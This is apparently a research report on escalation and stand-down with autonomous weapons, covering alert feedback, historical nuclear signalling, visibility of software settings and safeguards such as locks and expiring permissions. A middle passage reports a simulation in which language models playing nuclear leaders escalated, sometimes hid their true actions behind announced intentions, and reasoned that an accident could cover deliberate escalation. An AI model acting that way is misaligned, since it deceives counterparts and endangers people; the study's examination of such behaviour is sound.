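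Nobody has measured these shares for a real crisis, but the economist Thomas Schelling described much of what determines them. In an article on accidental war, Schelling (1960) argued that accidents lead to war only through decisions, and that leaders decide hastily when they think striking first brings a great advantage. Each side also assumes that its enemy is in the same hurry. Forces that can survive an attack therefore calm both their owner and the enemy, which lowers both *a* and *b* in the model.

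Schelling also distinguished systems prone to accidents from systems prone to accidental war. His example was the airborne alert, which might cause more accidents but would reduce the pressure to react to them. If an airborne alert doubled the initial disturbance from 1 to 2 but lowered both shares from 0.8 to 0.5, A would settle at about 2.7, slightly below the original 2.8. If the shares fell only to 0.6, A would settle at 3.1, and the airborne alert would have made things worse.

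### What automation changes

Automation can change the shares, the time each round takes, or both. If both sides install programs that match every increase in the enemy's readiness, each side has a share of 1 and the exchange doesn't settle. A program that responds only to an actual attack has a share of 0 until somebody fires.

Speed has a different effect. Suppose the two leaders need an hour to reach each other and agree to stop. The table compares rounds of 30 minutes with rounds of five minutes.

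| | After one hour of 30-minute rounds | After one hour of 5-minute rounds |
|---|---|---|
| *ab* = 0.64 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| *ab* = 1.2 | 3.6 | 48 |

Faster rounds bring the stable exchange to its limit sooner but don't raise the limit. In the unstable exchange, they use up the time leaders had to intervene. A level of 48 has no real meaning, because both forces would have reached their highest alert long before the leaders spoke.

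Speed may also raise the shares in practice, because staff with less time for checks will treat more ambiguous reports as real. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) reports the argument that reaction times in combat will eventually become too short for humans. People supervising the weapons could then neither check a report nor interrupt the exchange. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the resulting fear of "flash wars", which start and escalate before anyone has decided to fight.

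The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, probably the best-known case of rival programs driving each other in a harmful direction. Automated trading helped push American share prices down sharply within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. The pause worked because everyone trading the contract used the same exchange, but no third party can pause two hostile armies.

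A RAND study for the US Air Force gives some reason to treat these fears with caution, since it found that a single technology rarely causes deterrence to fail on its own, though it may contribute. The risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen older problems, such as the fear of being attacked first.

### Games with machines in them

Since no two autonomous forces are known to have alerted against each other, much of the evidence comes from wargames. In an early one with human players, described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed their weapons' autonomy settings during the conflict to signal resolve, which suggests that rivals could come to signal and respond to each other through these settings.

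RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A machine that notices when an enemy raises its alert but misses when the enemy lowers it could push its own side's alert up without bringing it back down. RAND was judging future systems and described its report as exploratory. One game can show that informed players find a route to escalation plausible, but not how likely that route is.

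More recent simulations let AI models make the decisions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn:

1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move.
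2. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different. The options ran from surrender to full strategic nuclear war.
3. Both actions took effect at the same time.
4. Occasionally, the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one. Only the model whose action had changed knew that this was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and an accident raised it to the maximum. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concession or surrender.

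In one scenario, a test of an alliance, escalation varied greatly depending on which AI models were playing. Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear strikes, and their game ended after 16 turns. The 19-turn game between GPT-5.2 and Claude escalated to the use of tactical nuclear weapons. But when GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one of them was slowly losing territory. In terms of the model above, these games had different shares in the same situation. Each pairing played only one game, so some of the difference could be chance.

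GPT-5.2's restraint mostly disappeared when it had a deadline. The median of the highest level it reached in each game rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is full strategic war. A share measured in calm conditions may therefore be a poor guide to behavior during an alert, when time is short. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

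Accidents, which happened in 86% of the games, are especially relevant to coupling because they resemble a local fault that a rival can see but can't interpret. Some models treated their own accidents as an opportunity. Claude, for example, reasoned that an unintended escalation could provide cover for a deliberate one. Human staff might do the same, but they might also call the other side to explain the accident.

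The results are much weaker evidence of how often real crises would escalate. The study had no human players for comparison, although Payne cites an earlier one in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Some prompts included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again, and every game ended with a winner, which probably discouraged compromise. The figure of 20 games in 21 applies to these models under these rules. *AI Arms and Influence* also tested chatbots as national leaders, a role nobody proposes to give them, rather than software that changes the settings of weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to proliferation and arms control, but it too examines language models' choices.

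Games are better at revealing possibilities than at estimating probabilities. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, lead author of the 2020 wargame report, says that a good game raises questions about what just happened and gives players insights they had not thought of. In a game about uncrewed ships and aircraft near China, run by two American research institutes, the experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols for these systems even if China refused to, or agreed and then ignored them. Breaking Defense called this conclusion counterintuitive.

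The feedback model suggests why this could work. If both sides start with shares of 0.8 and one cuts its share to 0.4, an initial rise of 1 settles near 1.5 instead of 2.8, even though the other side changes nothing. The calculation leaves out the risk of reacting less when the other side is about to attack.

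## Can a state signal resolve when the readiness of its autonomous forces cannot be seen?

Rivals can drive each other's alerts upward because each side sees what the other is doing, but governments have often wanted their alerts to be seen. The National Security Archive describes an "almost reflexive reliance on displays of military force" among American leaders in the 1950s and early 1960s, officially to deter enemies or support diplomacy. An alert meant as a signal achieves nothing if its intended audience misses it. That is a problem for autonomous forces, because much of their readiness would lie in software settings that a rival can't photograph.

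### How an alert can be convincing

Any government can claim that it is ready to fight, so a rival learns little from the claim alone. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that are more credible. Leaders can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example to mobilise troops, or they can tie their own hands by making a threat in public, so that voters and political opponents will punish them if they back down. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to Schelling's work in the 1950s.

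Schelling also described a third way, which is to raise a risk that both sides share. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two climbers roped together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump. But if one steps closer to the edge, both are more likely to fall, and the other may give in to end the danger.

All three routes depend on the rival noticing the change and being able to tell it from routine. Suppose that making a rival back down is worth 100 to a government that would really fight and 20 to one that is bluffing, and that a convincing alert costs 30. Only the first government would pay, so a rival that sees the alert can conclude that the threat is serious. If the rival notices only one such alert in four, however, the alert earns the serious government just 25 on average. Neither government would then bother with it. (These figures are invented.)

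The routes also depend on different audiences. For sunk costs, it may be enough that foreign intelligence officers see the signal, but a threat ties a leader's hands only if people at home know about it. In a declassified memo published by the National Security Archive, an American official recommended going to DEFCON 3 worldwide without "undue public notice", and also called military readiness "a clear warning" to the Soviet bloc and China. A quiet alert like that could show effort and raise risk, but it could not tie the president's hands, because voters could not punish him for abandoning a threat they didn't know about.

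### The open broadcast of 1962

When SAC went to DEFCON 2 on 24 October 1962, General Power broadcast an unscrambled alert message on open radio channels, according to JFK+50's *Missile Crisis Day 9* (2015). That source is a personal blog, but historians of the crisis tell the same story and generally think sending the message unscrambled was Power's own idea.

It is less clear how far the alert itself expressed the president's wishes. Wright (2015) says in *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Kennedy wanted to raise the DEFCON level carefully, to show both resolve and restraint, and was reportedly furious when his commanders went to DEFCON 2 without his approval. The Pentagon's records fit this account poorly, since General Taylor had approved the step in advance, and the National Security Archive says that Power was carrying out instructions from the Joint Chiefs. Moscow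 could not have known which parts of the message came from Kennedy, the Joint Chiefs or Power.

The signal was strong, since SAC had armed all its bombers and Kennedy had committed himself on television. But observers may mistake unrelated events for part of such a signal. Wright reports that on 26 October the head of Britain's bomber force extended a routine exercise and brought his aircraft to fifteen minutes' readiness without authority from London. Wright thinks Soviet intelligence probably took this as part of a joint plan.

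Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles two days later. It is hard to say how much the alert contributed, because he also faced a blockade and a possible invasion, and Kennedy had secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

### Nixon's secret alert of 1969

Governments that send signals often misjudge whether anyone received them. In 1953 Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told India's prime minister that the United States would probably fight harder if the Korean armistice talks failed, and assumed China would hear of it. Eisenhower later told President Johnson that a nuclear warning had played a decisive part in ending the war. State Department staff searched for evidence in 1965 but found no documents supporting the claim in such specific terms, according to the National Security Archive (2023). Burr and Kimball add that it remains unclear whether the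 message reached Beijing, or whether anyone there understood it as a nuclear threat. Richard Nixon, Eisenhower's vice president, believed the warning had worked.

As president, Nixon tried something similar against North Vietnam. In the spring of 1969 the Navy practised laying mines in the Philippines so that Hanoi would expect the United States to mine its harbours. According to the National Security Archive's account, the feint did not work on Hanoi. But two US Senate investigators found out about the drills and worried that Nixon was about to escalate the war.

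In October Nixon ordered a worldwide nuclear alert, apparently to make Moscow put pressure on Hanoi. The plan and orders survive in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Test of U.S. Military Readiness* (1969). They set these conditions:

- The measures had to be "discernible to the Soviets, but not threatening".
- They could not require extra money, consultation with allies, or any sacrifice of essential missions.
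- Commanders could not change the DEFCON.
- If journalists asked, spokesmen were to say that the forces were only testing their readiness.
- The measures would continue until American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had noticed, or until 25 October at the latest.

This plan gave up most of what makes an alert convincing. It involved almost no sunk costs because it used no new money, secrecy left Nixon free to back down, and measures that were "not threatening" could not raise the risk to both sides by much.

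The planners did think about how to attract attention. SAC started two days before the other commands, so that American readiness would seem to be growing. The Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean cut its radio and radar transmissions to suggest unusual activity. But nearly every order began by canceling training flights, and aircraft stay on the ground for many ordinary reasons.

Later measures were more provocative. The Navy shadowed Soviet merchant ships on their way to North Vietnam, and SAC flew nuclear-armed bombers over northern Alaska for 18 hours at a time, according to Burr and Kimball. The alert ended on 30 October, five days after the planned limit.

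Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, concluded that Nixon's secret nuclear alert had produced "the worst of all worlds", because it was both dangerous and ineffective. They also found that the message changed as it passed through the commands, because officers resisted some orders, ignored or only partly obeyed others, and carried out some more vigorously than necessary when that suited their own organisations. The article's abstract describes the alert as "loosely coupled to the president's orders". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*, Nixon had not told the generals his purpose, so they could hardly have tailored their actions to it.

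Moscow showed no concern. The Los Angeles Times suggests that Soviet leaders may not have noticed the alert, may not have cared, or may have had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon believed. Burr and Kimball think Soviet leaders may have found it pointless or not credible because the two countries were not in a crisis. The alert's purpose is still disputed. State Department historians who examined the classified record found "no definitive explanation" for it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). Soviet analysts, who could see only the movements of ships and aircraft, would have found it much harder to work out what Nixon wanted.

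### Announcements in 2022 and 2025

In two recent cases, unlike in 1969, the announcement was public and the military change was hard to find. On 27 February 2022, three days after invading Ukraine, President Putin ordered Russia's nuclear deterrent forces onto a "special regime of combat duty". The phrase matched no alert level that foreign analysts knew. Russia's defence minister said the next day that command posts had added staff, while American officials said they had seen no significant change in Russian nuclear forces. The United States did not raise its own alert.

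Putin's order put extra officers in a bunker, which cost little and was almost invisible, so it did little to signal resolve through sunk costs. It also tied his hands only loosely, because he had not said exactly what would make him use nuclear weapons.

The announcement may still have had an effect. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a Chinese view that Russia's mostly ambiguous nuclear threats did deter Western escalation. They also cite a report that American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. Such a collapse would have given Putin a reason to use nuclear weapons, whatever the readiness of his missiles. A vague announcement may therefore influence a rival that already fears nuclear use, but the effect of the February 2022 order can't be separated from everything else that made Western governments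 cautious.

On 1 August 2025, President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions". He was responding to Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, who had taunted him with a reference to Dead Hand, the nickname of the Perimeter system. Trump did not say where the submarines were going, or whether they carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that American submarines were always on combat duty.

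Navies build submarines to stay hidden, so no independent observer could confirm that these two had moved. Trump also hadn't said what he would do if Russia ignored him, so he had little to back down from. His statement may have conveyed irritation, but he could have made it without moving any submarines.

### What a rival could see of an autonomous force

Some of an autonomous force's preparations would be as visible as any other force's, but others would leave almost no trace. The table is a projection.

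| Change | What a rival might see |
|---|---|
| Dispersing drones to new sites | Vehicles, shelters and launchers on satellite images |
| Preparing to launch | Crews, fuel trucks, and more radio and radar activity |
| Putting more drones on patrol | The drones themselves, on radar |
| Widening the permitted area | Nothing, until the drones use it |
| Adding a class of targets | Nothing, until a drone attacks one |
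| Lowering the confidence needed to attack | Nothing, and even one attack would reveal little |
| Moving from approval to veto mode, or shortening the countdown | Perhaps a change in the messages between drones and operators |
| Letting drones continue after losing contact | Nothing, until a link fails |

Hidden changes in authority are not new. Eisenhower kept his pre-delegation instructions secret, and an air defence battery looks the same on weapons hold as on weapons free. But an older force usually had to do visible work, such as recalling crews and loading bombs, before it could use a new permission. For drones already on patrol, changing the settings may be the only step. Rivals might still learn of the change from intercepted messages, a break-in to the network or an informer, but how often that would work is not publicly known.

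The most obvious result is that a threat goes unnoticed. Suppose a government adds surveillance aircraft to its drones' target list as a warning to stay away. Its rival sees the same drones on the same patrol and sends its usual surveillance flight. The new setting has not deterred the flight, but it has made a shootdown likely. The government may then conclude that its rival ignored a warning it never received.

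Reassuring a rival is even harder. A government in a crisis may want to promise that its drones are in approval mode and will attack only what an officer has selected. But it would make the same promise if it had secretly switched them to veto mode, so the rival learns little from the promise. Leaders can repeat it over a hotline, but the rival still has only their word. Keeping the drones on the ground would be more convincing, but it would leave the government unprotected.

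A rival that can't tell the setting may reasonably prepare for the most dangerous one. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the drones near its border are in veto mode. It loses 1 if it prepares for veto mode unnecessarily and 10 if it fails to prepare when the drones are in veto mode. Preparing then makes sense whenever the chance of veto mode is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, so the rival prepares even though it thinks approval mode is four times as likely. Those preparations could alarm the drones' owner. The owner also has less reason to keep the drones in approval mode if the rival can't see that it has done so.

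The same arithmetic makes threats easier to convey than reassurance. A rival facing these stakes will be careful if it thinks there is a 10% chance that a threat is real, but it will relax only if it is more than 90% sure that a promise is true.

### Could handing the decision to a machine make a threat more credible?

Some theorists think that automation could solve the problem of credibility. They usually illustrate this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automatic nuclear launch system might work in the same way. A president might shrink from a suicidal order at the last moment, but a computer would launch regardless of the consequences unless someone had programmed it to take them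 into account.

An experiment tested this idea on British subjects, using an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. All of them first read that Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read a more explicit threat to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of this threat Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

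| Group | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes. 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024, with milder wording | Yes | Not by a statistically significant amount |
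| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | Yes. Support for defying it was about 9 percentage points lower |

The members of Parliament are the most interesting group because they are closest to real decisions. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both explicit versions, yet were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate when they could not reason with the opponent. The politicians may also have thought backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters.

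Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, 35% of the public thought nuclear use was more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Automation also raised the estimated chance of an accidental launch by about 13 points in that study. A leader who wants to frighten a rival might welcome the fear of an accident, as Schelling's climber does at the edge of the cliff, but his own country would share the danger.

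These experiments did not test threats that the other side cannot verify. Participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government would seldom be so certain, and Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about whether a system is on could weaken the threat. They also studied only nuclear weapons, leaving conventional threats to future research.

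A software setting is also a weaker commitment than throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, because it can be reversed. If an officer can switch veto mode off in a minute, the rival may expect him to do so once the danger becomes real. Removing the off switch would make the threat more credible, but nobody could then stop a mistaken attack. American policy requires operators of supervised weapons to be able to intervene, so a commander who follows it can't make his threat fully irreversible this way.

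Uncrewed weapons may also send a weaker signal because they put fewer lives at risk. A government that sends a warship with hundreds of sailors aboard would find it hard to do nothing if the ship were attacked, while one that sends drones risks mainly equipment. Players in RAND's 2020 wargame did signal resolve by changing autonomy settings, but players in a game can be told about a setting that a real opponent would have to discover.

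### What it would take to make settings visible

Declaring a setting is the easiest method. A government could announce that its drones will attack any unidentified aircraft in a certain zone from midnight. Such a warning may work even though nobody can check it, because even a modest belief in a threat is enough to make a rival careful. A public warning also makes it politically harder to back down. But an enemy can learn from it where the zone ends and what the drones look for, then stay just outside or disguise his aircraft. The government can leave out the confidence level and the countdown, since those details would help an attacker much more than an airline pilot.

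Reassurance needs stronger evidence, perhaps from inspection. The rival in the example, which sees a 20% chance of veto mode, could relax after even an imperfect inspection. If the inspection always clears a force in approval mode and catches one in veto mode slightly more than 60% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of veto mode to just under 9%, which is low enough. Checking a sample might be enough. If a government had put 20 of its 200 drones in veto mode, a random check of ten would find at least one of them about 66% of the time.

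Timing is a bigger difficulty than sampling, because an operator could send the weapons a new setting as soon as the inspectors left. The inspectors would have to stay with the weapons during a crisis, when a government is least likely to want foreigners at its bases. If they examined the software, they might also learn which signals it recognises and how to deceive it. Forces keep wartime reserve modes secret to protect this kind of knowledge.

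Cryptography could reduce what inspectors learn. Engineers can compute a short code, called a hash, from a weapon's settings file. Changing the file changes the hash, and a well-designed hash makes it impractical to work out the file's contents from the code. A rival could record the hash in peacetime and ask to see it again in a crisis. A match would show that the file was the same without revealing the target list. It would not show what the file makes the weapon do, and the rival would have to trust that the weapon was using that file.

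Visible hardware limits avoid some of these problems because they take longer to change. A drone with a small fuel tank can't suddenly patrol 500 miles away, whatever its software permits. Engineers could also make veto mode require a physical module, stored in a guarded depot some hours from the drones. This resembles storing nuclear warheads apart from bombers. If earlier inspections had established that the drones could not use veto mode without the module, a rival could watch the depot by satellite and have some confidence that they were still in approval mode.

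Each limit has a military drawback. If the drones have small fuel tanks, a rival can work out which places they cannot reach, and if their modules are stored in a depot, it can attack the depot. In a crisis, the owner would have good reason to move the modules to the drones before an attack could destroy them. The rival would see the trucks, so the move could signal resolve much as loading bombs onto aircraft does. The rival would also learn roughly how many hours it had left to strike before the whole force was ready.

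## Which checks can be kept during an alert, and how does a force stand down?

Keeping a module in a guarded depot is a check that an alert order can't remove by itself, because someone still has to fetch the module. Since the 1960s, nuclear forces have used a similar check called a permissive action link, an electronic lock that stops anyone from arming a weapon without a code. A higher headquarters normally holds the code.

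### Electronic locks

In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. With such a lock, having a weapon is not enough to be able to use it. SAC's bombs did not yet have these locks that October. If they had, SAC could have armed every bomber and still kept a physical barrier to using the bombs.

The always/never dilemma applies to locks, because a commander who expects to lose his communications will want the codes early. Once his crews have the codes, the lock no longer stops them from launching, though it would still stop a thief. Blair claimed that until 1977 SAC set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the lock could never delay a launch, but the Air Force has denied this.

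A lock on an autonomous weapon would probably work best on changes of mode. An air defence battery may have to fire within seconds, so a code for every shot would often come too late. Such a lock would also have prevented the operator who shot down Flight 752 from firing after his call failed, even if the target had been a real cruise missile. A switch to veto mode might happen only once in a crisis, and getting the code from an officer outside the unit would take a few minutes.

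### Taking missiles off high alert

De-alerting builds a delay into the missile itself, so that nobody can launch it on warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* compares several methods. Every Minuteman silo has a safety switch that protects maintenance workers by breaking the circuit that ignites the first stage. Crews could set all 450 switches in half a day to two days and reverse them about as fast, but a foreign government would find it hard to verify that the switches were set. Storing the warheads elsewhere, or putting a barrier over each silo, is easier to verify and takes much longer to undo.

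The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that governments would race to restore readiness in a crisis. Ford explains that each would fear being caught unprepared, so it would start earlier than necessary, and the faster one might be tempted to strike before the other had finished. Verification doesn't solve this. If it works well, each government learns at once that its rival has started, and if it works badly, both have reason to keep some missiles secretly ready. Barack Obama promised in his campaign to take weapons off "hair-trigger alert", but his administration accepted the objection in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review and left the missiles' alert status unchanged.

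The Union of Concerned Scientists replies that there would be no race to put missiles back on alert if the United States also removed the option of launching under attack from its war plans. Submarines at sea would still guarantee retaliation, so nobody would need to re-alert the silo missiles.

This is a good answer to the fear of a first strike. If one country needs 12 hours to restore its silo missiles and the other needs 24, the faster one has a 12-hour advantage, but attacking in that time would still bring retaliation from submarines it can't find. The answer is a weaker prediction of how a president would behave. He would have to leave hundreds of missiles switched off on the day he is most afraid, and he could order his staff to put the deleted option back. According to Ford, even Blair, a leading advocate of de-alerting, conceded that restoring forces during a crisis is destabilizing.

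When a weapon's readiness is a software setting, a message could restore it in seconds, so any race to re-alert would be very short. An enemy would have almost no window to exploit, but leaders would also gain almost no time to think. Physical separation would give leaders more time, but it would also give an enemy a longer window.

### Permissions that run out

A permission that expires unless someone renews it protects against forgotten orders and broken links. If headquarters renews veto mode every hour, for six hours at a time, the weapons can lose contact for up to five hours without losing the permission. A weapon that permanently loses contact will leave veto mode within six hours of its last renewal. With 24-hour permissions, the force could stay in veto mode through 23 hours of jamming, but a drone that missed a ceasefire order might go on attacking for a day.

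An enemy who knows the time limit can try to jam for longer than that and then attack, so what the weapon does after the limit expires matters as much as the limit's length. A drone hunting vehicles can return to base. A ship's missile defence could return to its peacetime rules for incoming missiles, since it probably should not revert to weapons hold during a battle.

Two ordinary failures could defeat the arrangement. A bored officer may renew the permission every hour without asking whether anyone still needs it, which a cap on renewals would help to prevent. The weapon also needs an accurate clock, and the Patriot battery at Dhahran shows that a military computer's timekeeping can be wrong.

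### Limits that no alert level lifts

Hard limits on area, number and duration reduce the damage when every other check has failed. In the earlier example of 200 faulty weapons, each made five mistaken attacks before anyone switched it off, for a total of 1,000. If each weapon could make only one attack before a person cleared it to continue, the total would be 200.

Getting the total down to 20 is harder. The weapons would need to share a running count, which depends on the network, or the commander would have to let only 20 of them attack. But 20 attacks would be too few if 100 enemy drones arrived. It therefore makes sense to set a generous limit for shooting down missiles and drones, and a strict one for attacking vehicles or people.

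In a war, crews may bypass a limit that nobody can change. At Malmstrom in 1962, airmen under pressure to get their missiles ready found a way around the safety rules. A slow official route, such as a hardware change that requires two commands and takes half a day, would give desperate crews less reason to improvise and leave time for someone to object.

### Confirmation before a change of status

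Independent confirmation takes minutes. In the 1979 alarm, it took six minutes to establish that the radars had detected no attack. Organisations have sometimes punished people for taking too long. In two American false alarms, staff at the warning centres reportedly took eight minutes to sort out confusing data, when they were supposed to need three or four. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that they lost their posts as a result. Anyone who heard about this would have learned to decide faster.

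Confirmation also has to rest on separate evidence. According to a *CNN* report that the Slovenian site 24ur summarises, American forces planned to intercept a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, and had aircraft and a boarding party ready. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, and it misidentified the material. He then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, a format officers trust. Officials looked into where the report came from only shortly before the operation.

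One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war". That is a guess about what China would have done, but the late check clearly mattered. Having ten officers read the finished report would have been a very weak check, since all ten would have relied on the same chatbot. A rule for raising an alert or changing a weapon's mode could require two reports that don't share a sensor, a database or an AI model. Under that rule, however, a force with only one working sensor might have to wait while a real attack arrived.

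### Updating a few weapons first

Installing updates in stages limits how far a faulty one can spread. The faulty update in the earlier example causes an average of one mistaken attack per weapon every 1,000 hours. If engineers install it on 100 of 1,000 weapons and wait a day, there is about a 91% chance that the fault will appear. The force would make an average of 2.4 mistaken attacks that day, compared with 24 if engineers had updated all 1,000 weapons at once. Meanwhile, the other 900 weapons run the old software, which may be dangerous if the update corrects a weakness that the enemy is using. The two versions also have to work side by side that day, which adds combinations that may be untested.

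Civilian experience suggests that urgent updates are the most likely to skip this step. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Customers could delay new versions of its main software, but the company sent this rapid update about new threats to everyone at once. It withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but by then many computers could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand. A fleet of weapons needs an older software version that it can return to without help from the network.

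### How American forces stood down in 1991

President George H. W. Bush ordered the best-documented large nuclear stand-down on 27 September 1991. Crews took the bombers off alert and put their weapons in storage, which lengthened the time to take-off from 15 minutes to as much as a day. Maintenance workers took no more than two days to visit the silos of 450 Minuteman II missiles and set the safety switches. The launch crews could still monitor the missiles. On 5 October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps.

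Ford considers this a weak precedent because both countries mostly stood down weapons they no longer wanted and kept powerful missile forces on alert. The stand-down also did not come at the end of a crisis. Still, it shows how much physical work a stand-down can involve even under good conditions, and standing down an autonomous force would be harder.

| Task | Minuteman II missiles in 1991 | An autonomous force after a crisis (projected) |
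|---|---|---|
| Finding the weapons | All in known silos | Some in flight, hidden or out of contact |
| Changing the setting | A worker sets one switch | Several settings, some affecting other units |
| Checking the result | The worker is there, and the launch crew monitors the missile | The weapon reports on itself |
| Undoing crisis measures | Little to undo | Emergency updates, added targets and waivers of review |

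### Reaching and checking every weapon

Weapons that are good at rejecting false orders may also reject a true order to stop, as people sometimes do. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974. He took leaflets about Japan's surrender for a trick and gave up only when his former commander came to relieve him in person. Expiry dates on its orders would help with a machine in the same position. A weapon could also accept weaker proof for a short pause than for a full stand-down. An enemy who forged the message would then gain half an hour, during which the real headquarters could send a message with stronger proof.

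Some weapons will probably miss the stand-down order however well engineers design the network. If each of 1,000 weapons has a 99.9% chance of applying it, the chance that all of them do is 37%. Headquarters then has to find out whether a silent drone has crashed, lost its radio or stayed in veto mode. In October 2010 a fault cut American launch centres off from 50 nuclear missiles for nearly an hour. Blair worried that the centres could no longer detect and cancel an unauthorised launch.

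Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, a weapon's reply may show the order it received instead of the settings it is using. People can also be wrong about a weapon's state. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without realizing that they carried nuclear warheads. Several people who should have checked did not, and nobody noticed the mistake for 36 hours. After an alert, inspectors should therefore examine a sample of weapons by hand, though this keeps those weapons out of use for a while.

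The order of the steps matters too. If aircraft drop their wartime identification codes while some batteries are still on weapons free, one of them could shoot down a friendly aircraft. It is safer to withdraw the batteries' permission to fire before changing the codes.

Forces need to practise standing down, and an exercise that ends with everyone going home tests only how they go on alert. A better exercise would put a tenth of the units out of contact and continue until headquarters had accounted for each of them. This would take extra days and might worry a rival, so forces should announce the exercise and hold it when tensions are low.

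### Standing down without looking exposed

The side that lowers its readiness first may look weak at home and be vulnerable for a time. Small matched steps reduce both problems. If two rivals each take a tenth of their forces off alert, check that the other has done the same, and then repeat, neither is ever more than ten percentage points less ready than the other. But at two days a step, standing down takes 20 days, and tired crews keep making mistakes during that time.

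A government can stand down faster where doing so barely weakens its defence. For example, it can recall drones patrolling near the border and return vehicle-hunting weapons to approval mode while keeping its missile defences fully manned. In 1991 the United States could safely move first because it kept its submarines and newer missiles ready.

### What stock exchanges can do

After the stock market crash of May 2010, American regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. At first, if the price of a large company's shares moved 10% within five minutes, trading in them stopped for five minutes. Later rules set a price band that moves with the market, and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. These pauses give people time to check whether a price is a mistake.

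Trading pauses have also had side effects. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 of them, and traders struggled to price funds that held paused shares. China introduced a halt for its whole market in January 2016 and dropped it after four trading days, because investors apparently rushed to sell before a halt could stop trading. A known limit can speed up the behaviour it is supposed to slow, and an army that expected a ceasefire at midnight might likewise attack harder in the last hour before it.

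The comparison has a more basic limit, since no authority can halt two enemies the way an exchange halts its traders. A government that pauses its own weapons has to trust its rival not to attack or keep enough defences running to survive if it does. Exchanges are a good model for halts within one force, such as a rule that its weapons stop after an unusual burst of attacks, but governments have to agree with each other on any halt that covers both sides.

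### Agreements on incidents

The United States and the Soviet Union made such an agreement for their navies in May 1972, after years of dangerous manoeuvres and several collisions. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, ships had to keep clear of each other and signal their intentions, and they could not aim guns or missile launchers at each other in mock attacks. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement didn't limit the number of ships or where they could sail, so neither navy had to give up much.

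Incidents became less common afterwards. In October 1973 the Soviet and American fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious collision, although Soviet ships practised attacks on the American carriers. The rules seem to have done more to reduce the risk of accidents than to limit deliberate pressure.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would include rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near other forces. They also suggested that governments could declare some areas off limits to autonomous weapons. A rival could check compliance without inspecting software, by watching whether a drone keeps its distance. But a drone that follows the rules in peacetime may not follow them after its settings are changed. The rules would also have to define "keep clear" as a number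 of metres, which an opponent could exploit.

### The US–China channel

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving "SI" (superintelligence), President Trump's preferred term for AI. China announced the same channel for "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both statements.

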